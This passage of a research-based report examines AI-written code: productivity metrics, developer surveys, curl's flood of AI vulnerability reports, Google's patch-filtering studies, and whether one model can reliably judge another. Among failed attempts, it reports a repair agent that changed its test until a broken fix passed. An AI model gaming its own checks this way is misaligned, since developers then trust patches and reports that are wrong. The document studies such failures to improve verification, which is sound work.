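Google's position may also have shifted. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports on a late November interview in which the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. That help includes debugging. The October report is stronger evidence than an interview remark because it was based on a formal assessment, but it describes an earlier period.

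### Why more code does not mean more correct code

The number of lines of code is a poor measure of work because the same change can be short or long. In METR's first trial, developers took longer to finish tasks with AI, but wrote 47% more code relative to the time they had expected the tasks to take. The increase in code could be due to chance, but the example shows why Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance and measured time instead. Counting pull requests has a similar weakness, since a developer can split one change into several pull requests.

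Even a count of finished fixes can mislead, because it includes wrong ones. Suppose a team used to merge 10 fixes a week, one of them wrong. With AI it merges 40, of which 10 are wrong. The team now produces more than three times as many correct fixes (30 instead of 9), but ten times as many wrong ones. If each wrong fix later takes up ten hours, as in the earlier break-even example, the additional errors take up 90 hours a week. The team saves time overall only if the 21 additional correct fixes save more than about 4.3 hours each on average, before counting review time.

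A count of completed work can include programs that pass their tests but are still wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a program that passed its numerical tests, but the physicist supervising the agent noticed that one of the program's calculations made no physical sense.

The same paper cites Demirer and colleagues, who followed what happens to code after developers write it. They found that the gains from AI were smaller for projects and releases than for commits, the individual changes that developers save. They also found more new applications on software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. This is evidence that counting changes overstates how much more software people get from AI. It doesn't prove that the extra work was wasted, because some of the new applications may serve a few people very well.

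### Surveys of trust and checking

Survey answers suggest that many developers use AI code without fully trusting it or always checking it. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, in which 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. At least 48% of respondents therefore did not fully trust AI code but sometimes committed it unchecked.

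Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. The wording of the questions also matters, because many careful developers would say they don't "fully" trust a colleague's code or their own. The 52% who don't always check may include people who skip only trivial changes. In METR's first trial, where the projects had strict standards, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code.

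*AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October survey by LocalStack, which sells environments for testing cloud software. In the survey, 65% of respondents said their teams produced at least twice as much code as before they adopted AI, and 54% said they encountered more bugs in AI-generated code. Respondents estimated that nearly 40% of AI-generated code never reached production, the version customers use. If a team doubled its output from 100 lines to 200, all of it from AI, and 40% never shipped, 120 lines would reach customers. That would be a 20% increase if the team used to ship everything it wrote, and a larger one if it did not.

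LocalStack's chief technology officer called testing "the new bottleneck" and presented the company's product as a way to relieve it. The company therefore has a reason to ask about testing problems and emphasise them, though the survey answers may still be accurate. Developers were more worried than managers about bugs and the effort of debugging AI code, so a survey of mostly managers could give a more favourable picture of the same teams.

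In November, *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) covered a study that concluded that verification "has not kept pace" with the use of AI. But shipping AI-generated code doesn't necessarily mean shipping it unchecked, since the teams that "admit" to it would include any that review and test every line.

Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, has used the term "verification debt" for the extra effort of understanding machine-written code. If a developer approves a patch without understanding it, whoever handles the next bug in that code may have to do that work instead.

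Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev about an assignment in which his students had to fix a security vulnerability in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed asking for confirmation in two stages, which sounded robust but did not work at all. About 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. This was a single class with no comparison group, but the result is consistent with the experiments in which people submitted wrong patches that passed the tests.

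Surveys are even weaker evidence of time saved. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's survey of how its staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the level of detail of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

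Developers seem to know which tasks are better suited to AI. In METR's first trial, AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Developers' sense of where AI will help most may therefore be useful for choosing tasks, even when they misjudge how much time it will save.

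## What do false bug reports and unchecked patches cost the people who maintain software?

Anyone can send a bug report or a patch to an open-source project, and its maintainers must check whether it is correct. In 2025, models made it easy to report bugs that did not exist, and the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, spent hours refuting such reports. These false reports had almost disappeared by late 2026, but the maintainers had more work than before because people were using models to find many real flaws.

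### Minutes to send, hours to check

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost 30 years ago and still leads its development. He estimates that phones, cars and other devices contain up to 30 billion copies of curl, so security reports take priority over nearly all other work.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg explained how AI had changed the balance of effort in reporting vulnerabilities. People used to spend a lot of time finding a vulnerability before reporting it. Now they can ask a model to find a problem and make it sound serious, then send the answer without understanding it.

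In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some members might have only three hours a week for curl. By early July, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the team did roughly 30 to 240 hours of work for each genuine one. Stenberg classed only about 20% of the reports as "AI slop", though he suspected that AI had produced some of the others too.

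Scanning a whole program can make the imbalance much larger. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours, and the company put the labour cost at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Contrast has an interest in making unsorted findings look expensive, and a real team might discard many of them in less than 30 minutes each.

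### An invented vulnerability

On May 4, 2025, a user called evilginx (2025) sent curl a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. HTTP/3 is a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, and it can send several streams of data over one connection. According to the report, a malicious server could set streams 3 and 7 to depend on each other. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory and crash it, and might let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

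The report included code for the server, a script to launch the attack, and output from GDB, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The output showed a crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame` and a value of `0x4141414141414141` in the processor. The letter A has the code 41, and the server's code sends long runs of that letter, so the value looks like proof that the attacker's data had overwritten memory.

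A maintainer who wanted to be sure that the report was false would have to do several things:

1. Search for the function. The prefix `ngtcp2` is the name of a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so searching curl's own code is not enough.
2. Read the code that really handles these messages. A reporter can get a name wrong and still describe a real flaw.
3. Set up the modified server and a version of curl that supports HTTP/3, then run the attack.
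4. If nothing crashes, work out whether the reporter used a different setup, and ask for the missing details.

According to Stenberg's slides, the function named in the report does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and processor values were made up. He told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

Asking reporters for details often made matters worse. Brockmeier recounts how some of them passed the maintainers' questions to a model and pasted back its apologies and new explanations. The maintainers were then disputing a model's answers with someone who could not judge them.

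A false report is harder to dismiss when it names only real code. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes such a report from December 2023, which claimed a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Within 19 minutes he had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He questioned the reporter and closed the case that afternoon. The report was neatly written and came with a proposed fix, which made it look as if its author understood the problem. Stenberg concluded that "better crap is worse" because a convincing false report takes longer to refute.

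### The end of the bug bounty

From 2019, curl paid rewards for reports of vulnerabilities, eventually ranging from $500 for minor flaws to up to $10,000 for critical ones. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities. But the rewards also gave people a reason to send reports that were unlikely to be right.

The project first tried to discourage careless reports while keeping the bounty. Under rules that Stenberg announced in May 2025, quoted by OSnews, reporters had to disclose whether they had used AI and would be banned instantly for submitting slop. Disclosure worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to AI use, according to Brockmeier, and banned reporters could open new accounts. Shaming people publicly helped a little.

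Others suggested a fee. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the bug was real, so a reporter would have to be right half the time to break even. Of the 415 reports curl had received by January 2024, when AI was still a small part of the problem, 141 (34%) described a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. At that rate, reporters would have lost money on average, and some who did useful work would have lost money too. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for a project that wants to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the site that handled its reports, had a way to collect one.

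The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports changed in March. There were more than ever, but most were now good.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Fewer than 2 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day | 15% to 16% |
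| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% |

Ending the bounty may have helped, but it probably does not explain most of the change. Stenberg saw little effect in the first days. In an informal poll, people from at least 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. Better models are a more likely cause, since they would affect all these projects. The poll cannot show how common the trend was, because people who had noticed it were more likely to reply.

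### Accurate reports in late 2026

In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months. These reports were too long but usually accurate, and they often included a good way to reproduce the problem. In May 2025, by contrast, he had said that curl had not seen a single valid security report made with AI's help.

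The clearest figures come from OSS-Scanner, a service with which Anthropic searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. curl joined after Anthropic found a flaw that the project rated high in severity, its first at that level since 2023. On November 5, the service reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
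|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner therefore found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but it mislabeled most of those problems as vulnerabilities. The 11% confirmation rate is not directly comparable with earlier rates because the curl project had become stricter about accepting minor flaws as vulnerabilities.

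The finding that was completely wrong recommended replacing curl's safe code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who trusted the scanner because of its good record and merged the change would have made curl less secure.

Many of the findings came with patches. Some were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. This is still an improvement on February, when Stenberg said that AI's patches were never good. Two weeks after the findings arrived, the maintainers had not yet dealt with 11 of the 41 real problems.

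Even a perfect patch would save only part of the work. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that for a confirmed vulnerability he verifies the claim, judges its severity, writes a patch, finds out when the bug entered the code and writes a public advisory, while corresponding with the reporter and the rest of the team. Some fixes also have to go into older versions that curl still supports. The release due on December 9, 2026 requires 43 such patches across three older versions.

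The number of confirmed flaws has grown faster than the project expected. In May, the project estimated that it would publish 55 in 2026. The September 18 issue of Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, put the total at 45, and the October 16 issue added 24. The December 5 issue reported another 19 awaiting publication, which would bring the total to 88.

Many of these discoveries do little for users. Stenberg says models tend to find problems that nobody has run into, such as odd combinations of options that no real program would use. The maintainers still can't ignore such a report if it describes a genuine vulnerability. CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, has an appeals process, so another organisation could add the flaw if curl's maintainers refused. A correct report can therefore take more work than it is worth, so the share of false reports is a poor measure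 of the burden on maintainers.

Stenberg is the main source for all these figures, and curl is not a typical project. He works on it full time with an experienced team, whereas he says the median open-source project has a single maintainer. A project like that would probably struggle with far fewer reports.

### Limits on reports and pull requests

curl's more recent rules limit how work arrives, whether or not someone used AI. On one day in May, the project received 18 security reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to the May 18 issue of *Daniel's week*. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports at all in July so that its maintainers could rest. Attackers could of course keep looking for flaws during that month.

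Since October 26, people have had to report curl flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that each report still takes as much work, but more people can share it. Outsiders can also check whether a proposed fix is complete. Researchers were already using models to look for omissions in curl's fixes as soon as the project released them, and they can now do this before the release. However, attackers also learn about a flaw before users have a fix, so serious flaws remain private.

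The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, in response to a steep rise in changes made with AI. Stenberg described this rise in the October 24 issue of *Daniel's week*. Some of the changes were poor, and contributors often pasted in long machine-written explanations. He suspected that some did not understand the change their agent had produced. The limit forces people to finish one change properly before sending many others, without requiring maintainers to guess who used AI.

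These contributors also reduce the maintainers' workload. By the November 21 issue, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and five newcomers had contributed at least ten changes each. Many had help from AI. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work, but he considers that worthwhile because the development team is growing. The project also uses AI reviewers, though a person still approves every change.

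The Linux kernel has published guidance on using AI to find bugs. In a comment on *The pressure*, someone involved in that work recommended that reporters write a short summary, leave out speculation about consequences and always propose a patch. The commenter said that long, alarming reports pressure the reader and are hard to postpone.

The security company Aisle reported problems in a less disruptive way. After scanning curl for vulnerabilities, it sent the project 160 other bugs, many with patches, and made clear that none was a vulnerability, sorting that Anthropic's scanner had largely left to the maintainers. The September 25 issue of *Daniel's week* says the maintainers considered most of the bugs genuine and fixed them in whatever order they liked, without a deadline. One of Aisle's researchers had also become the fourth most frequent contributor of changes to curl that year.

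### Patching faster than testing

Large companies face a similar backlog. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Organisations that use the software then have to install the patches without breaking their own systems. A security executive told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

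Waiting to install a patch is also dangerous. Google has warned that criminals use models to study patches and work out which flaw each one repairs (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Releasing a patch can therefore help attackers target anyone who has not yet installed it.

Deciding which flaws matter most can free up time for testing. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or about 1.4%. That suggests many patches could have waited for proper tests. But the count covers only known attacks, and nobody could have been certain in advance which flaws attackers would choose.

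A series of outages in November drew attention to hurried patching. The clearest case is a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which went down on November 17. AI had recently helped people find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, which runs many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after organisations patched these flaws, some systems did "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone offline during routine maintenance. Clayton's explanation leaves open whether the patch was faulty or someone installed it incorrectly.

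There is much less evidence that AI was behind the other outages:

- Microsoft traced the disruption of its email and office services partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It said AI and agents had not caused the outage.
- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments.
- Apple said an internal update had interrupted some of its services.
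- The Federal Aviation Administration had a network malfunction that stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The AP report also doesn't attribute any of them to code written by AI. If Clayton is right, the NSA outage shows what can go wrong when people rush to patch flaws that AI has found. More time to test the patch might have prevented the outage, but better code from models would not have.

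### A survey on AI-written code and outages

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In the survey, 81% said their organisation had suffered an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 93% said a hallucination had led to the wrong root cause for a problem.

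These are managers' own accounts, and Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging. The headline figure also counts organisations rather than code changes, so it is compatible with a low rate of faults per change. For example, if a large company releases 1,000 changes made with AI in six months, and each has an independent 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident, the company has an 81% chance of at least one. The survey also has no comparison with code that people wrote without AI, which causes outages too.

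The respondents estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. They also said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. If that estimate is roughly right, these companies are building up what Vogels calls verification debt.

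## Can automatic checks remove bad fixes before a person sees them?

Automatic checks can remove most bad fixes, but in the studies so far they also discarded many good ones. In one study at Google, filters raised the chance that a patch was correct from about one in nine to about one in two, but developers would have received patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs. These filters relied on language models, which can misread a bug report in the same way as the model that wrote the patch.

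### One patch through four checks

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks applied to patches from Passerine, an agent that repairs bugs in Google's own code. A patch that fails any check never reaches a developer. The table shows similar checks applied to the patch that skips the video site's age check when an account has no birth date.

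| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for the age-check patch |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The code compiles and its parts fit together | Passes, because every name in it is real |
| Existing tests | The behaviour that the tests cover still works | Passes, because no test uses an account without a birth date |
| Reproduction test | The reported failure no longer happens in the tested case | Passes, because the crash is gone |
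| Review by a second model | The patch matches that model's idea of a good fix | Depends on that idea |

If the second model checks only whether the site stops crashing, it will accept the patch. It will reject the patch if it checks that people of unknown age can't watch adult films, but it still may not trace the missing dates to the sign-up form.

The check against existing tests is also incomplete at Google. The company keeps most of its code in one enormous repository, where a change can indirectly affect a huge number of tests. Passerine therefore runs only the tests for code that depends directly on the changed files, so it can miss problems in code that depends on them indirectly.

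### Predicting success from the bug report

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested two filters on 174 bugs that people at Google had reported. Each bug came with a hidden test, which failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to fix each bug 20 times, and a patch counted as correct if it passed the hidden test. The researchers say this standard closely matches real correctness in Google's code. About 11% of attempts succeeded, and the agent fixed 47 bugs at least once.

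The abstention filter works before the agent starts. A smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the bug's title and description and a list of the agent's tools, but none of the project's code. It predicts the result in one word, "success" or "failure". The filter uses the probability the model gives to "success" as a score, and the agent skips the bug if the score is below 0.5. The score only has to be higher for bugs that are easier for the agent, and doesn't have to equal the true chance of success.

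The prompt lists five signs of a bug that the agent can probably fix:

- The report describes the problem and the required change clearly.
- It points to the right place in the code.
- The fix is likely to be small and local.
- Someone could reproduce the bug from the report.
- The report contains all the necessary information.

Four of the researchers worked out these criteria from 50 other bugs. With the criteria in the prompt, the success rate on the remaining bugs was 21%, compared with 17% without them. The bugs that passed the filter had longer reports, averaging 1,239 characters instead of 772, which mentioned more names from the code. People who write detailed bug reports may therefore get more automated fixes, although longer reports may simply describe easier bugs.

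Abstention left the agent 39 bugs to attempt. The paper's percentages imply that the agent could fix about 17 of these, out of 47 it could fix in total, so it skipped about 30 fixable bugs. With one attempt per bug, abstention reduces the expected number of correct patches from about 20 to 8 and the number of failed attempts from 154 to 31.

### Judging a patch by a description of a good fix

The second filter, validation, starts once the agent has written a patch:

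1. Software builds the patched code and runs the directly related tests. It rejects the patch if either fails, or if the agent's own last test run failed.
2. A language model receives the bug report and the original version of each file that the patch changes. Without receiving the patch itself, it writes a description of what a correct fix must do.
3. The same model then receives the patch, the bug report, the agent's test results and the description. It decides whether the patch fixes the bug and explains why.
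4. If the answer is yes, software turns the probabilities of the words in the answer into a confidence score. If the answer is no, the score is zero.

A team can accept every patch that gets a yes, or only those with the highest scores. The table shows the results of validation without abstention.

| Patches accepted | Share of wrong patches accepted | Share of correct patches accepted | Chance that an accepted patch is correct |
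|---|---|---|---|
| Every patch with a yes | 28% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Top quarter by score | 13% | 36% | 0.21 |
| Top tenth by score | 4% | 16% | 0.29 |

The last column is an average over bugs, so it doesn't follow directly from the other two. The build and tests alone gave 0.14, so a plain yes from the model added very little. The strictest setting doubled the rate but discarded 84% of the correct patches.

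The written description made a large difference. When the model judged the agent's full record of its work without a description, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches, and its yes-or-no verdict was no better than the build and tests. But the description may not explain the whole difference, because in the other version the model read the finished patch instead of the full record. The agent's reasoning in that record may have made a wrong patch more convincing.

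### What strict filters cost

Cambronero and colleagues got their best results by combining abstention with validation. Abstention improved the results even though validation also uses the bug report. The researchers suspect that a model shown a patch accepts it too easily, while a model shown only the report judges whether the report is good enough to work from.

The two right-hand columns below are a hypothetical calculation, which assumes that each bug takes 60 minutes to fix by hand, that running the agent costs nothing and that a developer checks one patch per bug without making mistakes. Under the break-even rule, each patch saves 60 minutes multiplied by its chance of being correct, minus the time it takes to check.

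| Filter | Bugs left | Chance that a patch is correct | Hours saved if a check takes 5 minutes | Hours saved if a check takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 0.11 | 4.6 | −24.4 |
| Abstention | 39 | 0.21 | 4.9 | −1.6 |
| Abstention, then every yes | 33 | 0.29 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Abstention, then top quarter | 25 | 0.35 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Abstention, then top tenth | 12 | 0.53 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

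The best setting depends on how long a check takes. A loose filter is best when a check takes 5 minutes, because strict ones throw away too many good patches. If it takes 15 minutes, the strictest filter is best, and using no filter wastes about three working days. The loss in the first row is somewhat too large because some attempts produce no patch to check.

The strictest setting leaves 162 of the 174 bugs for people to fix by hand. Its success rate of 0.53 is uncertain because it is based on only 12 bugs. The paper's abstract reports a combined gain of 39 percentage points, which fits a starting rate of 0.14, measured after the build and tests, better than one of 0.11.

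Both models in the study are now old. A filter helps less when the agent succeeds more often, and a better judge would discard fewer correct patches, so the best threshold for a current system could be quite different.

### Bugs that software reports

Some bug reports come from software instead of people. When a Java program crashes because it tried to use a missing value, called a null pointer exception, the report lists the functions that were running at the time. Google's agent attempted 198 of these bugs during normal use. The researchers did not use abstention because the reports were detailed enough to make every bug a reasonable candidate.

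Among the patches that passed the build and tests, 38% were correct, according to the code's owners or, for patches no owner had reviewed, the researchers. The share was 46% among the quarter of patches with the highest confidence scores and 62% among the top tenth. Selecting patches by a plain yes from the model again made little difference.

The other 50 bugs came from sanitizers, tools that check a running program for problems such as memory errors. Each of these reports included a reproduction test, so the agent didn't have to write one. But when the researchers compared the patches with the developers' fixes, they accepted only about half of those that had passed the test. With the strictest validation, they accepted 62%, or 65% in the version without a description.

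For these bugs, reading more patches worked better than filtering them. If a developer looked at four patches that had passed the reproduction test, there was a 74% chance that at least one was acceptable. Reading all four takes more of the developer's time but discards none of them.

Validation made the results worse for data races, in which two parts of a program interfere by using the same value at the same time. The usual fix is a lock, which makes one part wait for the other. The researchers suspect that the judging model accepted patches that added a lock even when the lock made the program wait too long. Such a patch may remove the bug and still be unacceptable, so not every rejected patch in this group was a wrong fix.

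### Writing the test and the fix together

Most bug reports written by people don't include a reproduction test. Developers who reviewed Passerine's patches said they strongly preferred fixes that came with one. Cheng and colleagues therefore had the agent write both a test and a fix for 120 bugs. They told it to write the test first, write the fix first, or choose its own order. With each instruction, it fixed about as many bugs as an agent that wrote only fixes.

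The danger is that the test and the fix can come from the same misreading of the bug report. The table shows how often a fix passed the developers' own hidden test when the agent chose the order.

| Patches counted | Share of fixes that pass the hidden test |
|---|---|
| All | 18% |
| The agent's test fails on the old code and passes on its fix | 44% |
| A second model also confirms that the test reproduces the bug | 45% |
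| The agent's test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix | 77% |

A passing test more than doubled the chance that a fix was right, but more than half of the fixes that passed were still wrong. Having a second model review the test hardly helped. Comparing the test with the developers' fix helped a great deal, but open bugs don't have one yet. Requiring a passing test would also have discarded 59% of the correct fixes, because the agent had not written a suitable test for them.

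Writing the test before the fix may make a passing test slightly more reliable. Among attempts that the agent finished by itself, 53% of the fixes with a passing test were right when it was told to write the test first, compared with 45% under the other two instructions. The agent usually wrote the fix first when it could choose the order. A test written after the fix can confirm what the fix does instead of what the bug report requires.

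The researchers read a sample of 63 failed attempts to see what had gone wrong. Most often, the patch contained no test, usually because the agent had written one and then deleted it as temporary. In other attempts, the agent changed the test until a broken fix passed, or abandoned a correct fix after an unrelated test failed. Sometimes it used all its steps pursuing a wrong explanation of the bug.

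In the last stage, for each bug, software groups patches that make the same change and picks one from the largest group. This assumes the agent is more likely to repeat a correct answer than a wrong one. After the checks and this vote, about 30% of the chosen fixes passed the hidden test. The bugs included some that Google's abstention filter would have skipped, so the rate in normal use could be higher.

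### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

Some detectors estimate whether code is wrong without running it. The simplest averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, on the theory that a model is less certain when it is wrong. More elaborate detectors use values computed inside the model. Researchers record these values while the model processes many programs, run tests to find out which programs are correct, and train a small classifier to predict correctness from the values.

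CodeTD, by Voronkova and colleagues, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It is based on the idea that a model makes mistakes when its code is too weakly connected to the request. It treats the tokens as points and the weights as links between them. It starts with the request's tokens joined together, adds the other links from strongest to weakest, and measures for how long parts of the code stay unconnected. A classifier combines these measurements from all parts of the model.

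The usual score for such detectors is the chance that they rank a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the scores for programs by DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model:

| Method | Basic exercises | Tasks that use libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 59% | 55% |
| Asking the model whether its code is correct | 57% | 53% |
| Best competing attention detector | 82% | 68% |
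| CodeTD | 86% | 69% |

Asking the model was no better than measuring the length of its code. CodeTD did much better on basic exercises, but its lead over other attention detectors almost disappeared on tasks that used libraries, which are closer to everyday programming.

The classifier also scores lower on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on one set of basic exercises and tested it on another, its scores for DeepSeek-Coder fell from 81–86% to 70–72%. For Magicoder, it scored 57% in one direction, while the average token probability, which needs no training, scored 70%.

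CodeTD can judge code written by one model using the attention of another. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its internal numbers, so a team could use an open model to judge the code instead. A bigger model isn't always better for this. Magicoder, with 6.7 billion parameters, worked best on code from most of the models and did better than one with 33 billion. The experiments covered only open models with up to 34 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work on code by today's best models.

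Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), uses hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each token. A classifier given only the hidden state at the end of the code or of the whole answer scored between 85% and 90% on programming contest problems, depending on the model. Giving it the states for the whole program did not consistently improve the results. On tasks that use libraries, the best scores were between 64% and 73%. A classifier trained on contest problems and tested on library tasks scored between 58% and 69%, depending on the model and the style of prompt.

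A detector is more useful if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. On one set of contest solutions, Klassert compared the classifier with methods that adjust a model's confidence after it has written the code. He measured how much each method improved on always predicting the average success rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. The classifier scored 0.59, and the best other method scored 0.47.

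CodeTD can't indicate which line is wrong. In the thesis, another classifier ranked the lines of programs already known to be wrong, and in the best setting at least one of its top three lines was faulty 81% of the time. Picking out faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were mixed in. A line was labeled faulty if a model had changed it to make the program pass its tests, so some of the labels may be wrong.

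These detectors judged new, mostly short programs, not patches to large projects. They would be most useful for deciding which output to check first, or for choosing among several answers. When CodeTD picked the best of DeepSeek-Coder's solutions to each basic exercise, the share of correct solutions rose from 39% to 57%. With scores near 70% on tasks that use libraries, a detector used alone would either let many wrong programs through or reject many correct ones.

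### Do the writer and the judge share errors?

The main objection to having one model check another is that both may make the same mistake, and then the check adds little. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the risk is greater for models from the same family, because they share much of their design and training data. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

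Cambronero and colleagues describe a case where this seems to have happened. A function at Google created links to pages of test results, but tests from one particular system needed a different kind of link. The bug report didn't explain how to recognise them. The right way was to look for a field called `ts_version`. The agent guessed from existing test files that the field was `archive_file`, and in simplified form its patch looked like this:

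```python
if "archive_file" in row:
    return sequences_link(row)
return details_link(row)
```

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the patch, the description of a good fix and the verdict. The description also named `archive_file`, and the judge accepted the patch as a perfect match. The description was based on the files the agent had chosen to edit, so a wrong choice of file could mislead the judge too.

A different model might have made a different guess. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Ten were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Opus found 43% of the errors between them, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%.

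The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the writer's own model. Different models did find somewhat different errors. Of the errors found by either of two reviews, both found 52% when the same model wrote them and 37% to 46% when different models did. The study's records of the reviews by the writer's model are weak, and Song excluded one set because nobody could confirm that it was unedited model output.

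Better models may not solve the problem. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) finds a similar pattern in code, where models' errors are much more alike than people's. Tests built mainly from models' output missed far more of the errors that people had made.

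Reviewers also miss many errors for other reasons. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into a Python project. (The number matches Google's study by coincidence.) The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

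| Study | Reviewer | Share of errors or wrong patches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cambronero and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with a written description, after build and tests | 28% |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, one review each | 43% |
| Shen and colleagues | Three Claude 5.5 models, depending on settings | 45% to 78% |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6, two reviews | 57% |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini | About 67% |
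| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | 92% |

These rates differ largely because the reviewers had different kinds of errors to find. At Google, nearly nine in ten attempts had failed, and many of the wrong patches were probably easy to reject. The Django patches that Shen and colleagues used had all passed the project's tests, so the obvious failures were already gone. The bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* were harder still to notice, since the projects had merged all of those pull requests. The best reviewers found almost half of the most serious bugs.

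*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models also often judge correct code to be faulty, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. Such instructions may therefore lead a reviewer model to discard more good patches without catching many more bad ones.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people review code but should not decide what a project merges. Google's filters fit this advice because a developer still reviews every patch that gets through. In the wrong-field case, the researchers think a little human feedback would probably have been enough for the judge to reject the patch or the agent to correct it. But the developer would have had to notice the wrong field name in a patch that had passed every automatic check.

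## Can mathematical proof replace checking by people?

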